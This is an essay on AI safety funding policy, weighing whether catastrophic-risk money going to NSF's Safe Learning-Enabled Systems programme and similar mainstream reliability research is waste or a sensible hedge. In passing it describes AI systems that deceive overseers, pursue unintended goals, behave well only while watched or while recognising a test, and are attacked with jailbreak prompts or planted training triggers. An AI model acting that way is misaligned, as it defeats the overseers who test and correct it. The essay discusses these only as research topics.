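# When catastrophic-risk funding spreads into mainstream trustworthy-AI research: waste or sensible hedge

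## What the money was meant for and what counts as drift

Funders of AI safety research have different worries. Governments, universities and companies pay for work that makes AI systems dependable in ordinary use, such as a car that can handle fog or a diagnostic program that flags the cases it is unsure of. Some philanthropists, and lately some governments, also fund safety research because they think much more capable AI systems could do harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war, or escape human control. Part of the money that donors set aside to prevent such a catastrophe has gone to ordinary reliability research, and people in AI safety disagree about whether this is a waste. Critics say the money is scarce and few others will pay for research aimed directly at catastrophe. Defenders answer that nobody knows what form the danger will take, if it comes at all. They say a broad portfolio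 covers more of the possibilities, produces tools that carry over to more dangerous systems, and trains people who can work on those systems later.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes very large and lasting harm, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Engineers use "catastrophic" more loosely. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, where participants agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a "catastrophic failure" in another. One of their examples of why the setting matters was a robot that spills water, either in a laboratory or in the home of somebody who needs assistance. A wet floor can seriously harm a frail person, but that harm is far smaller than the ones the donors worry about. Two funders who both want to avoid catastrophic failures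 can therefore be paying for different things.

Targeted work is research chosen because it should reduce catastrophic risk from the most capable general AI systems. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a grant for such work from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The grant supports a design called Scientist AI. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should lower the risk that it deceives its users or pursues a hidden agenda. The design is a response to concerns about systems more powerful than today's.

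Broad work is mainstream research on robustness, reliability, verification, explainability or fairness, chosen without regard to catastrophic risk. One example, whose value is clear without any theory of superhuman AI, is CRASH, a University of Virginia project that stress-tests the software of self-driving cars. According to the US National Science Foundation's award announcement, the team planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations in which a car may fail, then improve the software to prevent the same failure from happening again.

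Both definitions depend on why a project was chosen, and the topic alone can mislead. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Their proposal would not stand out among ordinary machine-learning papers. It counts as targeted because UK AISI funds it on the grounds that an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution might make it easier to steer a model towards safe outcomes. A reliability project chosen for other reasons counts as broad even if it turns out to reduce catastrophic risk, so the label does not show whether a project is useful. Auditing a portfolio by these definitions is awkward because funders routinely publish topics but publish their reasons much less often.

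Drift happens when money justified by catastrophic risk moves into broad work, whether or not anyone intended it. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a US research institute, awarded five seed grants totaling $685,000 in its second round, for work on AI-generated health information, trust in autonomous vehicles, disparities in education, social media during pandemics and disasters, and language models in universities. This broad work isn't drift as long as nobody raised the money by pointing to a catastrophe, and the institute's stated vision is simply AI that benefits all of society.

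### Three situations under one word

People use "drift" for at least three situations, and they call for different complaints.

A funding programme may drift from its stated purpose. Suppose a foundation invites proposals on AI systems that deceive their supervisors but, over successive rounds, gives the money to drone navigation because the drone proposals are better written. Comparing the awards with the call for proposals would reveal the drift. If they don't match, whoever selected the projects is at fault, and a stricter selection panel could fix the problem.

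A programme may also be broad from the start. In that case, the awards match the call and no one has broken a promise. A donor who contributed because of catastrophic risk accepted that breadth on signing. A critic has to argue with the programme's design rather than the winners, who did what they were invited to do.

Some funders would have preferred a narrower programme but accept a broader one to gain a partner. The partner may bring more money, programme officers, standing in universities or access to researchers who would never answer a small foundation's call for proposals. Whether the compromise was a good one depends on what the funder would have done alone, which outsiders can seldom see. Such a compromise can happen even in a programme that was broad from the start, when the host agency wanted a broad call and the donor would have preferred a narrower one.

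### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

The best-documented case is a programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that funds much of the country's university research. In February 2023, NSF published the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in partnership with the foundation Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk among other causes. NSF defines a learning-enabled system as any system with machine-learning components. It planned to spend $20 million, split evenly between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could request up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

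Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to the agency, a quarter of the planned total. It is unclear how much of the rest the government would have spent on such research anyway. Open Philanthropy described the purpose as foundational research on ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems, and it placed the grant in its focus area of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The case is relevant here because Open Philanthropy counted the money as spending against the risks of advanced AI but gave it to an agency with a much wider remit.

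Open Philanthropy also left the choice of projects to NSF, which managed the peer review and made the award decisions under the terms of the call. The two philanthropic partners could observe the process and read unattributed reviews and panel summaries, but their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. So Open Philanthropy had to exert any influence it had over the direction of the research before the call went out.

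Parts of the call read as though someone concerned about catastrophic risk helped write it, though that is a guess from the vocabulary. A researcher with that concern could have written a proposal that fit the call as it stood. NSF's list of behaviours to prevent included prediction errors, crashes, misplaced confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last of these is close to the central fear in AI safety, that a capable system will skilfully pursue a goal its makers never intended. The agency also said that safety may in some cases require new methods for reverse-engineering and inspecting the internal logic of trained models, to find behaviour that external testing would miss. It wanted better monitoring for hazards that nobody had foreseen. The eligible systems included foundational systems that others might later apply in many fields,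 as well as systems for medicine, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines.

NSF refused proposals that would raise safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. A donor who fears powerful AI would welcome this rule because it keeps safety money from paying for plain improvements in capability, although a real safety project could still produce them as a side effect. But the agency also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out work on defences against people who trick or tamper with a model. Such defences address one obvious way AI could contribute to a catastrophe, which is that somebody uses it to cause one.

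The required form of a proposal probably mattered more than either list. Applicants had to define end-to-end safety precisely, in mathematical or empirical terms, identify the assumptions about the environment under which the definition holds, propose techniques for establishing how far a system meets it, and validate those techniques in simulation, prototypes and real systems. NSF would return a proposal for a larger project without review if its validation plan did not include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. An engineer who works on flying robots can easily meet these requirements by defining the safe states as those in which the machine does not hit the ceiling, an example that participants in Alur's workshop also used. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent definition for a language model that might be hiding its intentions. The requirement was a sensible test of rigour,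 but it favoured fields that already had precise definitions of safety.

The reviewers also had no instruction to look for catastrophic risk. They scored proposals on NSF's two standard criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and on whether the applicants had dealt properly with the components, rationale, safety plan and validation. NSF's examples of broader impacts range from wider participation in science to national security and economic competitiveness. A panel could follow all these criteria without considering which project would do most to prevent a disaster.

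### What the programme funded

In its first round, NSF put $10.9 million into 11 projects, slightly more money and two more projects than it had planned for the year. This count groups the projects by the system each team said it would study.

| System studied | Institutions | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Virginia; Nebraska-Lincoln with Augusta | 2 |
| Robots and other autonomous machines | Princeton; Illinois with South Carolina | 2 |
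| Power grids | Virginia Tech with Berkeley | 1 |
| Generative models | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois | 2 |
| General methods, no single system | Wisconsin-Madison; Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania with Berkeley | 4 |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. Princeton's monitor is for self-driving cars as well as home robots, so it could move up a row. The agency spoke only of autonomous systems when describing the Nebraska and Augusta project, but the hazards in Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* are collisions with other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. The Illinois and South Carolina team is building a safe learning architecture for autonomous systems in general. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, listed space exploration, health care and power infrastructure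 among the areas it might affect. The project that Pennsylvania runs without a partner university has no named machine, but its team includes robotics experts, so it might belong with the robots. Moving these projects would not change the figure that matters most for the dispute, which is that two of the 11 projects were about generative models, the family that includes ChatGPT and its successors.

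The two projects are not much alike. Harvard's team proposed mathematically rigorous checks and fail-safes to keep generative systems from straying from their intended behaviour, and the project's title includes the phrase "Near and Long Term". Of the 11 projects, this one is the most likely to be targeted work. The team from UCLA and Illinois set out to assess the safety of AI programs under various scenarios. NSF listed benefits including fewer unexpected failures, less bias and discrimination, and systems aligned with human values and social norms. The agency did not mention mass harm or a loss of human control in any of the 11 summaries.

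The table does not measure how much the programme reduced catastrophic risk. Methods from the four general projects might or might not carry over to the most capable systems, and the type of machine used in the first experiment does not determine whether they will. Wisconsin-Madison's project, for example, is about detecting data unlike anything in training, a problem for language models as well as cars. The Michigan group works on a version of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, that estimates the whole spread of possible outcomes instead of the average, so that rare bad ones stay visible. Each summary is also only one to three sentences from a press release about work that had not yet begun, so it describes what the agency funded but not whether it worked.

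The second round is harder to reconstruct. Proposals were due in January 2024, and *Science of Safe AI* confirms that the agency selected investigators in both years. The programme's own page, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is now labelled "archived" and links to funded projects instead of listing them. Two awards can be traced clearly through other pages. One went to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois, who received $800,000 to monitor, improve and certify foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, described their plan to compute, from a model's output alone, how inconsistent it is and how prone to invent things, and then to reduce both by further training or repeated prompting. One of the project's three parts is called "Alignment Safety", which here means that answers should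 serve the user's objectives, above all by not being false or misleading. In AI safety, alignment more often refers to the problem of systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. A reader who classified projects by keyword would misclassify this one, or at least would have no good reason to be confident about where it belongs.

The other award returned to moving machines. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech received $400,000 for work that combines control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods and runs from October 2024 to September 2027, according to NSF's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*. His system uses a learned model of the world to predict how well a safe course of action will turn out, and then updates what the machine does. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial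 Intelligence* gives the example of a drone that meets strong wind, a telephone pole or a person in its path. Two awards, one on language models and one on autonomous machines, are too few to show whether the second round leaned further towards generative models than the first.

The programme's investigators met in Philadelphia in February 2025. According to the workshop report, *Science of Safe AI*, most of them came from control theory (the mathematics of keeping a machine on course), cyber-physical systems (machines in which software governs physical equipment) or formal methods (techniques for proving that a program meets its specification). The report also names autonomous systems for control and robotics as the "catalyst" for the programme. Open Philanthropy, however, filed its grant under advanced AI. Judging from these two accounts, the partners funded the same programme with different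 systems in mind.

The organisers seem to have noticed that the field they had assembled was narrow. The announcement, ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, lists among the meeting's purposes "to broaden the scope of SLES", the programme's initials, by including themes from the wider AI community. Alur and his colleagues invited researchers in machine-learning theory and natural language processing. One of the four working groups dealt with attacks and defences, a subject the 2023 call had excluded. Its topics included prompts that get a language model to ignore its safeguards and hidden triggers planted in training data. Participants also discussed models that reason at length and act over long periods. They argued that industry gives safety less priority because it is hard to turn into revenue, and that governments should pay academics to study it. They have an obvious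 interest in that conclusion, but it may still be right.

The programme was broad from the start and kept to its stated purpose. All 11 first-round projects concern the safety of systems that learn, as the call required. If anything, the awards were narrower than the call, which was open to medicine, finance and criminal justice, because they went largely to researchers who work on making machines move safely. It is less certain than critics might assume that Open Philanthropy had to accept this breadth to gain a partner, since its own stated aim of guaranteeing the safety of machine-learning systems was about as broad as the agency's. Open Philanthropy plainly gave up the right to choose the projects, as anyone who joins a large public funder has to expect. People in AI safety had disagreed in public about whether to seek this agency's money at all.

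### A call that named alignment

UK AISI worded the purpose of its Alignment Project differently. It launched the programme in July 2025 with over £15 million, and in *Our priority research areas* it asked for ways to mitigate "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". It asked applicants how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger our collective security, even when they may be trying to, and how to design systems that do not try in the first place. Researchers call the first problem control and the second alignment. To be eligible under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, research has to contribute to one or the other.

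The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each for relevance, among other things, and shortlisted 101. It worked with those applicants on their theory of change, meaning their account of how the research would lead to the outcome the funder wants, and then announced 60 grants. The announcement listed the total funding available as £27 million, but UK AISI says on the project's site it awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round.

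The programme named its aim but still funded 60 projects across a range of disciplines, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. In one, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of advanced AI, including what follows if a system can deliberately forget. That seems a risky and unconventional project to fund. Every team had to explain to a funder what its research would do about misaligned AI, which the American applicants did not have to do.

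Having many partners did not broaden the British call either. UK AISI listed nine at the launch and six more with the first grants, including government bodies, charities, investors and AI companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which put in £5.6 million. Joint programmes therefore do not have to be broad. The difference is more likely that UK AISI, which was set up to deal with the security of advanced AI, wrote the British call and picked the winners, whereas Open Philanthropy left the selection to a general science agency.

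The comparison has limits. The British call came more than two years later, when many more researchers knew what alignment meant and had reason to apply. It also accepted applicants from companies and from abroad, while the American programme accepted only US universities and non-profits. Applicants also write what a funder wants to read, and a proposal that mentions alignment on every page may do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. When UK AISI announced its 60 projects, they had no more results to show than the 11 had when they were announced. The British programme does show that, at least by 2025, a public body could ask for targeted work by name and get far more proposals than it could fund.

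In the American case, money that Open Philanthropy had filed under the risks of advanced AI went into a programme that paid mostly for research on robots, vehicles, a power grid and general methods, while the donor only observed. This is on record, but it is unclear whether the same $5 million would have prevented more harm elsewhere, and so whether the outcome was a loss.

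## The case that drift wastes catastrophic-risk money

People who call drift a waste are claiming only that targeted work would have done more to prevent a catastrophe. They don't have to think broad work is bad. The full argument has four premises.

1. A catastrophe caused by AI is likely enough, and would be bad enough, that preventing it matters more than the other good the money could do.
2. Few funders pay to prevent it.
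3. Preventing it takes research aimed at preventing it.
4. Broad work has other payers.

If all four premises are true, every dollar that drifts moves from research that nobody else will fund to research that somebody else would have funded anyway. Advocates tend to argue for one or two of the premises and assume the rest.

People in AI safety disagree less about the danger itself than about the other three. Those who campaign for public money for safety research usually do so because they think AI could cause a catastrophe. The better targeted work is than mainstream research at preventing one, the less likely a catastrophe has to be to favour targeted work, and if the gap is wide, even a modest probability is enough.

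The belief that few funders pay for catastrophic-risk research goes back to some very small estimates. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 Effective Altruism Forum post by a PhD student, collects several of them, including Seb Farquhar's 2018 total of $9.09 million. That total left out anyone working on verification, auditing or transparency "for other reasons". It is small partly because Farquhar counted by purpose, so anyone who cites it as proof of neglect has already assumed that purpose matters. More funders have arrived since then. UK AISI has its £27 million for alignment, and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences put $10 million into 27 projects on the basic science of AI safety (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). It is still fair to say there are few funders, but a grant that drifts today probably leaves a smaller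 gap than it would have in 2018.

The premise about other payers rests mainly on the fact that companies have trouble selling systems that fail. One commenter on the 2020 post, whose job was to get AI models working in hospital radiology clinics, relied almost entirely on this fact. The commenter was criticizing safety research that most people would call targeted, done at Anthropic, an AI company, and at the non-profit Redwood Research.

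### The focus argument

The 2020 post claims that academics in neighbouring fields contribute about as much to AI safety as people who work on it deliberately, or more. In the comments, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave that claim a weight of about 30%. He thought it more likely that the post had been too generous to academics, because alignment "probably requires really focused attention", and people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of the core problems. His argument relies on the third premise, that prevention takes research aimed at it, and doesn't depend on who else pays.

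Another commenter suggested why this might be so. A well-developed field helps with nearby problems by supplying tools and people who know how to use them. But as the field grows it branches, and progress slows in the directions few of its members care about, so a hard problem there stays unsolved until somebody works on it directly. For instance, a team that wants a car to recognise fog can stop once it does, and has no reason to check whether the system behaves well only while someone is watching.

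We can quantify the disagreement with the transfer rate, which is how much a unit of broad work reduces catastrophic risk as a share of what a unit of targeted work does. The post assumed that a unit of adjacent academic work is 80% less effective than a unit of deliberate work, a transfer rate of 20%. Shlegeris suggested working backwards from results instead, and guessed that the dedicated field had done about 70% of the work by value, leaving 30% for academics. If academics had put in the same amount of relevant effort as the dedicated field, the transfer rate would be 30/70, or about 43%. If they had put in twice as much, it would be about 21%, close to the post's assumption, and if they had put in ten times as much, about 4%. Since the post's case depends on academia being very large, Shlegeris concluded that the discount must be much steeper than 80%. A donor deciding where to send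 the next dollar should care more about this rate than about the 30% that academics contributed in total.

The 70% is a guess, and the evidence behind it is thin. The post listed nine useful academic contributions from roughly two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. It added that two pieces of the dedicated field's work from 2019 alone seemed more significant. Shlegeris pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the post's claim about productivity. The author replied that the nine were only the ones that had come to mind, and agreed that weighing contributions by value would be better than counting people.

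Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, made a similar judgement about one large branch of broad work. He rated out-of-distribution robustness, the study of how systems cope with inputs unlike their training data, 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety. Wisconsin-Madison's NSF project is in roughly this area. Critch called his scores entirely subjective, so they show little more than that an informed person shared Shlegeris's view.

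A weaker version of the premise, that AI safety takes deliberate effort, is easier to accept. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on technical ways to prevent large-scale harm, begins its list of claims by stating that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". But the same list describes alignment as a matter of "robust reasonable compliance", which sounds much like what reliability engineers already do. People who accept the weaker premise can therefore still disagree about whether a robustness grant pays for any deliberate safety effort.

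Two readers who commented on the 2020 post took the focus argument to different conclusions. One thought that nearly all dedicated safety work advances safety more than AI's capabilities, while most mainstream work is neutral or advances capabilities more. If so, drift could do harm as well as waste money. The other was unsure whether working without the right motive cuts the value of research by 10% or by 98%, but thought a large figure was a reason to change academics' motives, since that would make them far more useful. A funder who accepts the focus argument could still pay academics, provided the grant changes what they are trying to do.

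### Wentworth's selection argument

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thinks even people with the right motive mostly work on the wrong things. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he argued that the field selects for problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not they are likely bottlenecks to humanity's survival. He compared this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

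Wentworth explains the mechanism with two imaginary newcomers. One works on extracting a model's knowledge when people cannot check its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees no way to make progress on it, and leaves for policy work. The other studies debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a person judges between them. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. Wentworth thinks the second researcher has done nothing about any probable bottleneck. The funders in the story favor easy problems unintentionally, because they can easily see results but can't easily measure how those results affect humanity's survival.

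He adds that drift also has a psychological cause. People who meet a problem with no obvious starting point tend to turn to an easier one, then find a reason why it was the right choice. He expects that if they are argued out of one reason, they will just find another.

The same selection would help explain why NSF's awards leaned towards robotics, where safety is easier to define. But Wentworth aims his criticism at dedicated safety researchers, many of whom he believes came through effective altruism's student groups, and does not single out mainstream academics. He would like to recruit people with the skills of a physics postdoc, who are plentiful at universities, and give them a community mostly separate from the current field.

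Wentworth's argument gives only weak support to complaints about drift. The loss from drift is the difference in value between the work the money funded and the work it would otherwise have funded. If most targeted grants go to tractable problems that don't matter, as he argues, then moving one of them into robustness research loses very little. His premises imply that drift is a serious waste only if the funder would otherwise have found one of the exceptions.

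Wentworth also took the central claim as given and said he was not trying to convince the many people who reject it. He conceded that under his model the easy problems might happen to be the right ones. His critics replied that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so a researcher who ignores tractability could spend years stuck on something irrelevant. One critic saw the field's history almost the opposite way, arguing that alignment research became grounded only when people started experimenting on real models. Someone familiar with MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, disputed his account of recruitment because only about a fifth of its recent participants had been undergraduates. The selection effect is plausible, but Wentworth doesn't measure how much of the field's work it has misdirected.

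### How little money goes to choosing the research

One response to Wentworth's problem is to pay people to work out which research would matter. In September 2026 an alignment researcher argued on the forum LessWrong that hardly anyone does, and guessed that such analysis gets about 0.1% of alignment funding. People mostly do it in their spare time, while writing grant applications, or inside funding bodies and AI companies, where they have little reason to publish and some reason to say what sounds good. The idea came from a friend who said he might give more to alignment if he could tell what would be useful.

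The 0.1% is a rough guess from someone who does this kind of research and would like more money for it. Other participants doubted that the money would help. Wentworth replied that thinking about what to work on is one of the most common ways to avoid the hard problems, though he would pay people who already understand those problems to explain them. A researcher on an alignment team said that the clearest signal comes from trying an idea and seeing where it fails. Someone else asked how an analyst could choose between research programmes without relying on the same subjective judgement that researchers already use.

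The field's history suggests that funders have not been good at anticipating how it would develop. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which tracks 323 events and 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, finds that money and research attention rarely line up, and that one tends to follow the other by years. A critic who compares a drifting grant with a well-chosen targeted one may be applying a standard that funders seldom meet.

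### The argument over NSF money

People in AI safety argued about mainstream money most directly in January 2022, about a year before NSF published the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call. NSF had asked the public to suggest topics for a different programme, the Convergence Accelerator. In *Action*, Murphy (2022) urged readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to coordinate their replies and propose AI safety. Murphy quoted the researcher Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had seen a coordinated response some years earlier lead NSF to choose disinformation as a topic. That topic received $9 million, some of which funded Dori-Hacohen's own research.

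Larks, who published yearly reviews of AI safety research under a pseudonym, expected NSF to fund work labelled AI safety that had little to do with the original concern. Grant reviewers could have impressive qualifications but understand the problem poorly. Good safety researchers would prefer private donors, who decided faster, so NSF would be left with academics from related fields who could reword their existing research as safety. Larks thought these academics would dilute the field. Murphy accepted that some money would be wasted but thought a reasonable chance of more good research was worth it.

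Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good. He had talked to several people who took government grants, and he believed they all regretted it because the money had distorted their research. He cited nanotechnology as a field that government funding had derailed. He also worried about hostile newcomers and about prestigious research setting off a race to build powerful AI. Habryka called this a very rough outline, and he named no grant recipients, so readers can't check whether they regretted taking the money.

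Larks and Habryka thought there was plenty of money for prevention, whereas the usual argument about waste assumes it is scarce. Larks noted that the programme's budget was only $12.5 million, and was confident that existing donors could fund $170 million of good proposals if anybody wrote them. Both thought the shortage was of people able to do the research. Their objections relied instead on the premise that research has to be aimed at the problem. On their view, mainstream money can damage the field even when it costs safety donors nothing. Open Philanthropy's later $5 million would then be worse than wasted, since it helped to bring the agency in.

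A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Action* described how the damage might happen. Suppose mainstream academics adopt today's dominant way of understanding alignment. Once many people have built on it, a new paradigm has trouble gaining acceptance. Suppose also that researchers outside the mainstream would have found a better paradigm a year later, and that academics starting with that one would have solved the problem two years faster. Going mainstream early would then have locked the field into the slower route.

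When someone asked whether this was likely, the commenter declined to put the chance of something similar below 6%. In the example, the better paradigm starts a year late and saves two years, so the net loss is one year. A 6% chance of losing a year is an expected loss of about three weeks, which extra funding could easily make up if it sped up research in the other cases. But the average is a poor guide if dangerous systems arrive during the lost year, because then there is no solution when people need one. The commenter recommended taking precautions when introducing the field to academics, which is milder than keeping them out.

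One participant, replying in favour of NSF, said that people in AI safety exaggerate academia's bad incentives and undervalue having many more very intelligent people on the problem, and counted legitimacy among the biggest benefits. Another thought the field's standing with governments and universities would matter more than the money, since officials are more likely to trust research that outsiders find credible. *The role of academia in AI safety* goes further, claiming that the problem needs experts in machine learning and will not get solved without academia. *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants* urges researchers to apply partly to educate the officials who give out the money. There was some precedent for such outreach, as a handful of established academics brought alignment to mainstream machine-learning researchers in the field's early years, according to Transformer's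 *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

One LessWrong participant leaned slightly against NSF involvement but made a forecast that both sides could use. They thought the most likely result was that much of the money would go to "pointless stuff" and a smaller amount to very valuable work, and that the field would grow and diversify. They expected this to reduce risk overall if there was enough time before powerful AI arrived. But they also feared that the possible harms were much larger than the benefits, and compared them to the harms of government-funded experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

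That forecast is easier to accept when taxpayers pay for the pointless part. The 2022 campaign asked for government money, so a wasted grant would have cost safety donors nothing directly. But the size of the pointless share matters a great deal for Open Philanthropy's contribution.

As a compromise, Murphy suggested asking NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model. Most alignment researchers seemed to think it useful, and such a concrete subject left grantees less room to drift. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call included it among many other topics. *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, which announced the call on the Alignment Forum after a year of negotiation, described that breadth as normal for NSF. Larks might have predicted the awards that followed, but the award summaries do not show whether anyone had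 simply reworded old research.

### Whether funders can recognise targeted work

The hardest assumption to defend in the case against drift is that a funder can tell targeted work from irrelevant work before paying for it. A participant in the discussion of *Defining alignment research* said that researchers can judge their own motives much more easily than the long-term impact of their work. Funders have trouble judging either. One reader who spent about two hours on the papers and websites of academic safety groups could summarise the research quite quickly but struggled to work out why anyone was doing it. Another reader thought that some work done without catastrophic risk in mind was more relevant to that risk than work done with it in mind.

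Specialist funders have the same difficulty. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to other researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it would consider only people nominated by experts with a strong record, because it could not evaluate more. Nominations save time, but they probably favour people who think as the nominators do. The most valuable research may also be the hardest to recognise, since someone working on a problem with no accepted method can go years with nothing to publish, which looks the same as failure from outside.

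Research aimed at catastrophe may still be necessary even if funders cannot distinguish it from mainstream trustworthy-AI research. But they could not then fund it reliably, so funding a wide range of work would waste less money than the critics think.

They answer that a funder only has to choose better than a panel that, like NSF's, never has to ask whether work is relevant to catastrophic risk. Even a weak ability to spot relevant work should improve on that. Machine-learning authors already have to explain why a reader should care about their paper, and the funder can similarly ask applicants for a threat model, meaning an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe, and therefore which research could prevent it. Wentworth also suggests asking whether the work would still be relevant after the rest of the problem has been solved and other things have changed unpredictably.

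These checks would catch the clear cases. An applicant who wants to steer drones through wind and can't explain how this relates to catastrophic risk should seek funding elsewhere. The checks would help much less with robustness or interpretability, where a plausible threat model is easy to write and hard to check. Expert review would not settle these cases either. A panel chosen by Wentworth would probably reject most proposals on debate, while a panel of debate researchers would fund several, and both would believe they were funding targeted work.

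## The optimist and generalist cases for broad funding

Optimists and generalists both defend broad funding, but they disagree with its critics about different things. Optimists think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, so they see the spread of funding into mainstream research as moving money from a remote danger to harms that people already suffer. Generalists may think a catastrophe is quite likely, but they doubt that anyone knows how it would happen, and so doubt that anyone can say with confidence which research would prevent it.

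An optimist and a generalist can support the same grant for different reasons. Suppose a foundation meant to fund research on deceptive models and ends up paying for tests of hospital software. An optimist is satisfied if the tests catch software that harms patients. A generalist also needs some reason to think that the tests, or the people who learn to run them, will help when AI systems are more dangerous. Proof that reliability research does nothing against catastrophe would therefore undermine most of the generalist's case but not the optimist's. The optimist's case is mostly vulnerable to proof that a catastrophe is close, which would leave the generalist's intact.

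### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, set out the optimist's view at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society a great deal but remained under human control. They describe what they consider the median outcome and don't assign probabilities to it.

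Much of their confidence comes from how slowly people adopt technology. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and then organisations change how they work. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child mistreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistics. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours. That figure is two years old, but they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

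Slow adoption of AI is a better reason for optimism about jobs than about safety. The writer Derek Thompson accepted the argument for jobs, since American growth was still average and unemployment was below 5%, but he thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that their case on misuse had never depended on slow adoption. Attackers do not have to wait for companies to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about avoiding catastrophe therefore has to rest on control and on society's defences.

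Narayanan and Kapoor think engineers can keep control by fairly ordinary means. Developers can audit a system before release, monitor it in use, limit its access to what the task requires, install circuit breakers that stop it, and prove that critical code meets its specification. Several of these methods come from the fields that NSF's programme drew on, so an optimist would see its awards as part of AI safety, not a diversion from it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on alignment. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, so they would put the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training.

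Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help to show whether it is. They liken it to an asteroid that astronomers, in early 2025, gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. More observation would do little to settle a 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade.

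They doubt this mainly because organisations try systems on small jobs before trusting them with large ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they put it in charge of anything important. But a system that behaved well only because it recognised the test would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. People can examine a model's internals, and better AI also makes deception easier to detect. They add that how useful it is to examine internals depends partly on how much money goes into interpretability, which targeted funders support.

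The asteroid comparison also gives an optimist a reason to fund some targeted work. If research can show whether the risk is zero, the answer is worth having even for someone who expects it to be zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept a calculation that starts with a probability of catastrophe. *At a glance*, an index of their writing, lists a 2024 essay whose title calls such probabilities too unreliable to inform policy. They object that forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to calculate from, and so give personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. That is a fair complaint about the numbers, but a donor still has to divide the money, and any division implies a view of how likely a catastrophe is.

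### What the optimists would fund

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal technology, then discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic risks. A donor who agrees might be glad to see money leave catastrophic-risk research but disappointed that NSF spent it on work such as making robots safer, which does nothing for the press.

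Their account of markets also makes the vehicle projects look less urgent. They note that Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving companies they compare, led the industry on safety, while Cruise was about to close and Uber had sold its self-driving unit. They think poor safety records contributed to both outcomes. Social media companies felt much less pressure, because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product. An optimist who follows this reasoning should give most to research on harms that are hard to trace, and leave much of vehicle safety to companies and regulators.

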